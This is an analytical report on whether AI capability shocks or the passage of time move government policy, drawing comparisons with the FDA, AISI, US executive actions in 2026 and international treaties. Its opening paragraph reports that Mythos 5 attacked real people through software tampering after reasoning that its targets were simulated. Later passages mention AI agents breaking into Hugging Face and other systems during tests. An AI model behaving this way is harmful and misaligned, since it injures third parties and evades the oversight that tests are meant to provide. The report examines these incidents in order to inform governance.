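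*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model seems to think the setting is fake. After the incident of July 2026, the researchers studied why Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

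Government tests can still give good reason to delay a model, but they are becoming a weaker reason to approve one. This seriously limits any law that lets a developer release a model once it passes the tests.

### What the medicines regulator needed

In 1960, 22 years after the 1938 drug law, the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians to review drugs. The pharmaceutical industry had grown enormously in that time, but Congress had given the agency little reason or money to hire more.

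The FDA's drug review staff grew when its funding did. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and within about five years it had used the fees to add some 600 people to its drug reviews. Approval times fell sharply. The FDA was already more than eighty years old in 1992, so its age can't explain the timing.

Frances Kelsey, one of the FDA's seven full-time reviewing physicians in 1960, could keep thalidomide off the American market because the law made the manufacturer send her its data and wait for an answer. In that case, a larger staff without that legal power couldn't have protected the public as well. AISI has roughly ten times as many technical specialists as the FDA had reviewing physicians then, but it can't make a company send it a model or delay a release.

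The comparison with the FDA is unfair to AI testers in one respect, because the pill Kelsey reviewed did not change while she waited for more data. AI testers face a new and more capable model every few months and have to keep replacing their methods.

### What time alone can build

Years of practice give a test team things it can't buy. Britain's AISI can compare a new model with dozens of earlier ones because it tested those when they were new, and it knows which of its own methods failed. Its reputation also helps it recruit. A country that starts today can copy much of the software, which should make its first year easier than AISI's was, but its staff will have to gain their own experience.

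A government loses this learning when the people who have it leave. The American centre had its first director within three months and published its first evaluation at about the same age as Britain's did, but in later years it lost much of what it had built in its first. A quiet year would probably have improved the centre if its budget had been secure, but would not have done so with an acting head and a tenth of its staff looking for other jobs.

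Computing power and secure test facilities depend on money, which a finance ministry can provide in a single budget or withhold for years. Access to models depends on companies' consent unless a law requires it. Britain's experience suggests that companies cooperate more willingly with good testers, who give them free, expert help in finding faults. But after three years of good work, AISI still had no right to see Mythos 5.1 in December 2026. A clause that might create such a right had come before Parliament in October, after AI agents under test that summer had acted against real companies and people, in one case during a test by AISI.

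## Do jumps in AI capability move policy more than passing years do?

British ministers sought powers to inspect AI companies only after the incidents of summer 2026, which suggests that a shock prompted them to act when years of good testing had not. One case could be a coincidence, but three capability shocks allow a better test. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

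If governments become better prepared mainly as years pass, their policy activity should look much the same in the months before and after a jump in AI capability. If jumps matter more, some of the action that follows one should come from officials who had opposed acting, and that action should address what the jump demonstrated.

| Shock | Policy just before | Policy in the months after |
|---|---|---|
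| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The EU's proposed act had no rules for general-purpose models, and Britain planned to rely on existing regulators | British taskforce after 5 months, EU Parliament's vote for new duties after 7, Chinese measures after 9, American reporting order after 11 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A new American president was about to drop federal AI rules | Bans on DeepSeek's products in government, and a failed attempt to block state AI laws |
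| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No federal duties on frontier developers | Testing agreements after 4 weeks, an executive order after 8, a ban on one company's foreign users after 9 |

Comparisons over many months can confuse the effect of a jump in AI capability with the effect of passing time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it. Any difference between the two groups could come from ChatGPT or from a year of ordinary learning, because there was no comparison group of officials unaffected by ChatGPT. Reversals within a few weeks are better evidence because they leave less time for ordinary learning.

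### Britain changes course after ChatGPT

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and examines why it attracted so much more attention than DALL·E, an OpenAI image generator that was already open to the public. One explanation it gives is that business endorsements of ChatGPT made the technology look serious and drew in more journalists. Birkland wouldn't have counted the launch as a focusing event, because it did no sudden harm to any place or group. The launch is a better example of a capability shock, and it suggests that a demonstration can put AI on the agenda without a disaster.

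The launch didn't change British policy at once. On 29 March 2023, four months later, the government published its plan to leave AI to existing regulators, an approach it called "proportionate and pro-innovation" (quoted in Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*). Within a month ministers had announced the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in November they held an international summit on AI safety. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that the biggest developments were about displacing the new plan, when one might have expected them to be about implementing it.

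In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) draws on a tradition of policy analysis that emphasises ideas to explain why the plan changed so soon. He attributes the change to a sense of crisis and to the description of the problem as a threat to all of humanity. This would explain why the change did not come as soon as the chatbot was released in November, since warnings of an existential threat did not dominate the debate until the spring.

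Rishi Sunak's government approved a plan without a safety institute and then created one within weeks, which is hard to explain by the passage of time. Sunak became prime minister a month before ChatGPT's release and might have taken up AI safety even without ChatGPT, perhaps more slowly. A study of how people framed the issue can't easily rule that out.

The framing affected what the government built. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung argues that regulators shouldn't let visions of extinction crowd out more ordinary concerns, such as generative AI's effects on journalism and on the places where people meet online. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane similarly criticizes the first international initiatives on generative AI as narrow and technocratic. Someone who considers extinction the most serious risk would reply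 that the crisis finally drew attention to it. The shock produced a body that tests models for dangerous abilities, but it did little about jobs or the press.

The sense of crisis faded. By November 2025 Sunak, now out of office, thought that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", and he was satisfied that companies were volunteering their models for testing (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). A month later more than 100 British lawmakers were still asking for the promised bill on frontier AI (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). This is the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, in which attention shifts elsewhere but the new agency remains.

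Politicians in Sweden reacted less to the same shock. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. It found that the debate became more substantive and more concerned with risk, but that academics led it while politicians stayed relatively silent. The findings are preliminary, and opinion articles don't record what ministers do in private. Swedish politicians also had a reason to stay quiet, because the EU was already writing rules that would apply in Sweden.

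### DeepSeek and the race with China

DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models at an apparently much lower cost. Investors sold AI shares, and Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, suffered a record one-day loss in market value. American models already had similar abilities, but people were surprised that a Chinese company had matched them so soon, so officials mostly treated the release as news about a race between the two countries.

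*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use that race as an argument against rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to stay ahead. Three weeks after R1's release, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited DeepSeek as a reason Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order.

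The Trump administration made this turn before DeepSeek became famous, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused it. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and three days later he told officials to end what remained of Biden's AI policy. The fall in share prices that made DeepSeek famous came the following week. DeepSeek gave the administration a better argument for a course it had already chosen, much as people in the garbage can model attach a solution they already like to a new problem.

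Abiri, who strongly opposes deregulation, thinks DeepSeek's success supports keeping safety rules, because any lead a country gained by dropping them would soon disappear. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of deregulation could answer that when a lead is this small, even a short delay might lose it. The same shock can therefore strengthen the case for or against deregulation, depending on whether people fear the rival country or the technology.

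Governments acted quickly against DeepSeek itself. The US Navy banned its app on "security and ethical" grounds, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after the release, Australia issued a direction on DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and the Czech cybersecurity agency later published a warning. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that such policies should distinguish the remote service from a copy of the model that users run on their own computers. Only the remote service sends users' data to DeepSeek. The bans protected government data but did not help officials find out about dangerous abilities in any company's models.

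### Eight weeks from Mythos to an executive order

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. It discovered thousands that nobody had known about, some of them severe and in widely used operating systems. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to roughly fifty organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

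The American government was on bad terms with Anthropic at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and a federal judge blocked that decision in March. Officials had spent a year removing AI rules, and now they had to respond to a dangerous capability held by a company they were fighting in court.

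In early May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to voluntary government testing of their models before release. The White House meanwhile drafted an executive order with a 90-day review. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing after objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut the review to 30 days.

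Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes how it works. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design those tests. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software weaknesses. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

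A memorandum on the government's own use of AI, issued on 6 June, required tests of AI systems used for national security and banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens. It also let agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects this last power to the dispute with Anthropic.

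### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. It was the same model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. Fable 5 added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

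Officials cited a demonstrated way around the filters, which another company had apparently told them about, according to the Brennan Center. The officials never published the directive or a specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models offered similar help. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After training a filter that stopped the method, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

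In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest because the government asked it to. It released the model on 9 July. No law required the delay, which was based on the company's voluntary testing agreement from 2024. But after the order against Anthropic, a company might reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused.

### An accord, a task force and three bills

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and other cases of AI agents breaking into real systems followed. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately pace AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and pausing at agreed checkpoints to test what models could do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

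The White House answered with self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that he called "morally binding". Under its four layers of oversight, a company sets up internal controls on its models, a separate internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it mentions that laws may follow (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump signed another order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

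On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among its members. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Its first meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding what the federal government should do about AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, and the deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December.

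The task force is building a system for companies to report breaches and other failures. Its leaders have warned that they won't tolerate late reports (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies would have more reason to heed the warning if a federal law required the reports, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion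 draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

| Date in 2026 | Federal step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Testing agreements with three more developers | Nobody |
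| 2 June | Executive order with 30-day reviews | Federal agencies |
| 6 June | National security memorandum | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| 12 June | Ban on foreign users of two models | Anthropic, for less than three weeks |
| Late June | Request to delay GPT-5.6 | Nobody |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Nobody |
| 15 October | Super Intelligence Force starts work | Nobody outside government |
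| By early December | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Nobody unless Congress passes them |

In eight months, the federal government used legal force once to stop a company from releasing an AI model. At the start of December, no federal law required frontier developers in general to test a model, report an incident or wait for permission.

### Was it Mythos?

Federal action still looks nothing like a steady build-up. In the 442 days between Trump's inauguration and the Mythos announcement, the government took one modest step towards overseeing frontier models, when the AI Action Plan recommended testing them for national security risks. In the next 191 days it took five: the testing agreements, the June order, the ban, the accord and the task force. If the six steps had been randomly spread over the whole period, the chance of at least five falling in the last 191 days would have been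 about 1%. That figure overstates the evidence against a steady pace, because some steps led to others and another analyst might count them differently. But the administration had also reversed its position, which a slow increase in readiness doesn't explain.

Mythos may have had less to do with the reversal than the dates suggest. In May the White House was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' two sources for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said this work had started before Mythos. In February Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, had already told a reporter that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". Klare mentions earlier evidence that advanced models were getting around their developers' restrictions.

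The Pentagon framework was narrower than the June order, however, because it dealt with AI that governments bought, while the order dealt with models before anyone outside a small group could use them. Mythos therefore probably widened and sped up work that some officials had already begun. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, consider Mythos one of several factors that accelerated the order. The claim that officials started early also comes from a single anonymous source, and officials may want people to think they had a plan.

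Mythos explains the spring's policy activity better than the autumn's. By 29 September it was almost six months old, and the accord's promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" clearly refers to the incidents of the summer. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters in many places were angry about data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. Election dates are fixed whatever AI can do, so some of the autumn's activity is evidence that the passage of time moves policy too.

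Shocks also depend on time, because they occur when AI progress reaches a point that alarms officials. Other companies were close to building models like Mythos, so even without Mythos, one of them would probably have caused a similar shock within months. A year in which AI improved as fast as it did in 2026 would probably contain a shock, while a year in which it barely improved might be as quiet for officials as the years before ChatGPT.

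### What the government already had

Some of the response was fast because officials could use arrangements that already existed. The May agreements extended the testing arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted in August 2024 to three more companies. The Commerce Department could act three days after Fable 5's release because it already had powers over exports. The June order also took up ideas from Biden's revoked order. Axios noted at the time that many of the proposals under discussion had appeared in Biden's order, including a government role in checking safety tests before release.

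This helps explain why the government took eight weeks to issue an order after Mythos but eleven months after ChatGPT, though the two orders differ too much for a strict comparison. Biden's order covered many more subjects and required companies to report. The 2026 order had no such requirement, which made it easier to agree on. If the reporting rule proposed in 2024 had been finalized and kept, officials would also have had a legal right to see test results from models that met its size threshold, regardless of which companies were on good terms with the president.

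Officials made less use of the people who knew most about testing. The June order gave no role to the federal testing centre, then called CAISI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that the centre announced its May agreements, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. The order instead gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that the Treasury was given a leading role because it was one of the few departments that still had its cybersecurity experts.

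The evidence therefore partly supports the hypothesis that governments build up capacity over time and use it after a shock. Old agreements, powers and drafts all saved time in 2026. But the government had also spent fifteen months dismantling some of its capacity, and it ignored some of what was left, so earlier preparation helped less than it could have.

Europe had neither access to Mythos nor the power to demand it, so it had to negotiate. Its right to demand models would not begin until August, and in the spring Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed Washington's permission to share Mythos. Anthropic and the Commission reached an agreement on 1 June, eight weeks after the announcement.

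### A response shaped by the last surprise

The June order measures danger almost entirely by hacking ability, because Mythos was good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never count as a covered frontier model. The September accord is broader and mentions biological and chemical threats, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

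Voluntary review also depends on which developers take part. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, expects careful companies to participate, careless ones to stay away without consequences, and Chinese developers not to submit models to the American government. Ferren thinks the leading American companies will cooperate, if only to avoid tougher rules. Both views can be right, because those few companies currently build most of the models that worry officials. The arrangement will weaken as other developers catch up. The Brennan Center adds that nobody knows what happens if officials still disagree with the developer after 30 days, though the developer appears to be free to release the model anyway.

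The ban on Fable 5 was the firmest action of the year and the least prepared. It came ten days after an order promised a testing process, before anybody could have built one. Anthropic closed the gap in its filters within three weeks, so the ban arguably worked. But officials published neither their reasons nor their legal basis, so other developers can't tell what would lead to another ban, and officials have no standard to apply. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration's policy is less predictable because it is ready to change course whenever the president's views shift.

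None of these measures would have caught the incident that came next. The review in the June order takes place before a developer shares a model with outside partners, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Hugging Face's own security team stopped them without knowing where they came from. Perez finds similar gaps in many countries. Of forty laws and other documents on AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements on how to stop an AI system. He also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. That figure depends on how the models read the incident reports, but even a large error would leave many incidents in which nobody stopped the system.

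A government that prepares only for the last surprise will usually be late for the next one, as happened in 2026 even though the surprises were three months apart. The hurried measures could also disappear as quickly as they were introduced, because every federal step from April to October depended on the president's authority or companies' consent, as the 2023 order and the first testing agreements had. After ChatGPT, Britain at least kept an institute with its own staff and budget. In December 2026, the United States had no testing centre as securely established, and the three bills that would give it a permanent regulator had not passed.

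## Do international agreements need a disaster first?

A permanent American regulator would have no authority over a laboratory in China, so common limits on frontier models require agreements between governments. So far, governments have agreed to very little that is binding. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that this is because the main powers don't want binding rules, rather than because of a lack of foresight. They think it may take a crisis to change the powers' minds.

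### Why the main powers hold back

Most of the largest AI companies are American, and the United States can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international agreement that would restrict them. China, according to the paper, can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Without inspections, neither country has much reason to trust the other's promises. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology and a share of the investment, so they are reluctant to press for strict rules.

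International bodies are poorly placed to overcome this reluctance. Few can enforce anything, and the UN seeks consensus, which tends to produce texts weak enough for every member to accept. Wilkinson and colleagues also contrast the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act with the $527 billion that the biggest data centre builders might spend worldwide in 2026. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a regulator can test a model without paying for the data centre that trained it.

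A crisis could end the deadlock by making inaction worse than agreement. Leaders would have less time to argue, and opponents would find it harder to block a decision. The paper's examples include financial markets frozen by AI failures, autonomous weapons that start a conflict, and a model that turns out not to be under human control. The researchers warn that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably a good kind. Much of the paper is about what to prepare beforehand.

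### Three crises compared

The paper's main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so no government could expect to benefit while its rivals suffered. Officials understood how losses spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries already had experts, data and emergency powers. By the end of 2010, governments had made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, replaced a weaker body with the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold.

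Poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in these reforms. Basel III also isn't a treaty. Each country has to write the standards into its own rules and can do so late or incompletely. Even the best of the three cases therefore produced less binding international law than one might expect.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments and operations. A security researcher stopped it the same evening by buying a web domain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months earlier, had enough expertise to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. This is good evidence that expertise helps a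 country respond. But Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack led to very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. It is therefore weak evidence that crises bring countries together.

COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and probably several times as many in reality. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but it couldn't make governments follow its advice. They chose different policies, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The United States took no part, the treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and governments had still not settled how to share samples of dangerous pathogens.

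Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that crisis-driven governance works best where institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. The pandemic suggests that institutions also need usable powers before the crisis. By 2020 the WHO had existed for more than seventy years and had binding regulations on reporting outbreaks, but it could do little more than advise. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, a central bank could lend billions within days on its own authority.

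All three cases are crises, so comparing them can help explain why some crises lead to more than others, but not whether governments would have reached agreement without one. The histories of older treaties are more useful for answering that second question.

### From warning to treaty

| Agreement | Early warning | Shock shortly before signing | Signed | In force | Warning to signature | Signature to force |
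|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on notifying others of nuclear accidents | March 1979 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 7.5 years | 1 month |
| Convention on assistance after nuclear accidents | March 1979 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 7.5 years | 5 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | None | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 10 years | 20 months |
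| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | June 1974 | None | March 1985 | September 1988 | About 11 years | 3.5 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1974 | Ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 13 years | 15 months |

As with the domestic laws, another historian could choose other starting dates. The table counts from the accident at Three Mile Island for the nuclear conventions, from Ireland's first proposal at the UN for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from the first scientific paper on the danger for the ozone agreements. Physicists warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945, and counting from then would add 13 years to the third row.

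The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. By the end of September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had signed two conventions. One requires countries to promptly report accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries ask for help and give it.

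Governments could move so quickly because they already had a suitable forum, and much of the work had been done. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, employed nuclear engineers and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing little radiation. Foreign governments studied the accident but sought no treaty, since it had harmed nobody abroad. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, the drafters turned this advice into legal duties.

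American nuclear companies responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators set up an international association modeled on it. The smaller accident had produced a model that became far more useful after the larger one, which fits the hypothesis that capacity builds up over time and is put to use after a shock.

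The two conventions were also easy to obey. Warning a neighbour causes a government some embarrassment, but improving an old reactor can be very expensive. Governments didn't sign a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

### A treaty between rivals without an accident

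No accident or attack led directly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington and banned most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost five years longer. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons seem more urgent, but the treaty wasn't signed until nearly four years later.

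The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested them keep them, while other members agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. Most of the burden therefore fell on countries other than the two that dominated the negotiations. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states than on limiting their own models.

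Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis surely influenced the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a defender of the crisis theory could call them the shocks behind it. But if any frightening event in the previous 23 years counts, the theory is as hard to test as Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event. Governments also signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before any disaster in either place. Those treaties were easier to agree on because they mostly banned military activities that no country depended on yet.

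### What the ozone hole did and didn't cause

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. CFC producers disputed the theory and fought regulation for years. The UN Environment Programme started treaty negotiations in 1982, and governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985.

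Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer eight weeks before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, on 16 May 1985. The publication therefore can't have caused the convention.

The Vienna Convention committed its members to research and data sharing, set up regular meetings, and created a procedure for adding protocols with binding limits, but it didn't require anyone to cut CFCs. At the same conference, governments asked the UN Environment Programme to continue negotiating a protocol on CFCs and to aim for a signing conference in 1987. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the year they had targeted before the public heard of the ozone hole.

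The ozone hole may have affected the contents of the Montreal Protocol. It alarmed the public, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, after failing to agree on any cuts in 1985. But DuPont, the largest producer, had also dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 as substitutes became more realistic, and the Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. Nobody can say with much confidence how much each of these influences mattered.

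When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists hadn't yet established what caused the ozone hole. Researchers flew instruments through it that month and, about two weeks after the signing, reported strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. The discovery probably had its greatest effect after the signing, by helping to strengthen the treaty. In 1990 governments replaced the plan to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out, using the meetings and amendment procedure that the earlier agreements had created. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

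Governments can therefore reach serious agreements without a disaster, even with their rivals, if the main powers want the same outcome or the duties demand little of them. Disasters mostly shortened the final stage. After Chernobyl, that stage took five months, but the IAEA had needed years to become an organisation that could use that time. Wilkinson and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a crisis *may* be necessary for AI, because the two main powers want different things and the duties could demand a lot of them.

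### Five conditions and one failure

Some writers on AI governance have compared cases like these and identified five conditions under which a warning event tends to lead to an international agreement:

- an institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that point the same way
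- a workable remedy that is ready to use

Chernobyl met all five. The March 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan is a useful check because it received the same maximum severity rating but led to no new treaty. The IAEA still existed, and it was clear that a tsunami had disabled the plant. Switzerland proposed a remedy, which was to amend the 1994 safety convention to require improvements at existing reactors. But the worst harm stayed within Japan, and countries with many old reactors didn't want an expensive new duty. Governments instead adopted two non-binding documents, an action plan in 2011 and a declaration in 2015.

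The five conditions explain Fukushima well, but the fourth, aligned interests, can be as circular as the idea of a policy window, because observers often judge whether interests were aligned by whether an agreement followed. The Montreal Protocol casts some doubt on the second condition, because governments signed it when the general theory about CFCs was well supported but scientists still disputed the cause of the ozone hole. The list is more useful for identifying in advance which conditions are missing than for predicting what will happen.

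The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met few of the conditions. OpenAI's admission soon made the cause fairly clear, but the harm fell mainly on one company, there was no AI equivalent of the IAEA, and the American and Chinese governments had not agreed on a remedy. On this account, a treaty was unlikely, and none followed.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Date | Meeting or text | Main promise | Legal force |
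|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, Britain | 28 countries and the EU will study frontier AI risks together | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 companies will publish safety plans, and governments will work on shared risk thresholds | None |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Members will protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force |
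| February 2025 | Paris summit | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | None |
| August 2025 | UN resolution | A scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue | Advisory |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | Countries will spread AI's benefits more widely | None |
| September 2026 | US-China statements | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | None |

The promises at the summits became firmer for about six months and then weaker. At Bletchley, the United States and China signed the same declaration, which named the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models. At Seoul, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. More than two dozen governments also said they would work on common thresholds in time for the next summit.

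The Paris summit produced no such thresholds. Its statement covered subjects such as jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The United States did support the Delhi declaration, but that was voluntary and concentrated on economic benefits. The summits' names changed too, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi. Countries without frontier developers can reasonably say that access matters more to them than a model they will never build. But on managing advanced AI, governments had promised less in February 2026 than in May 2024.

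Some of what the early AI summits started has lasted. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio still publishes. The Seoul summit led to a network of AI safety institutes whose members can exchange findings about specific models. Britain and the United States did so when they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which was the closest any of these arrangements came to readiness in practice.

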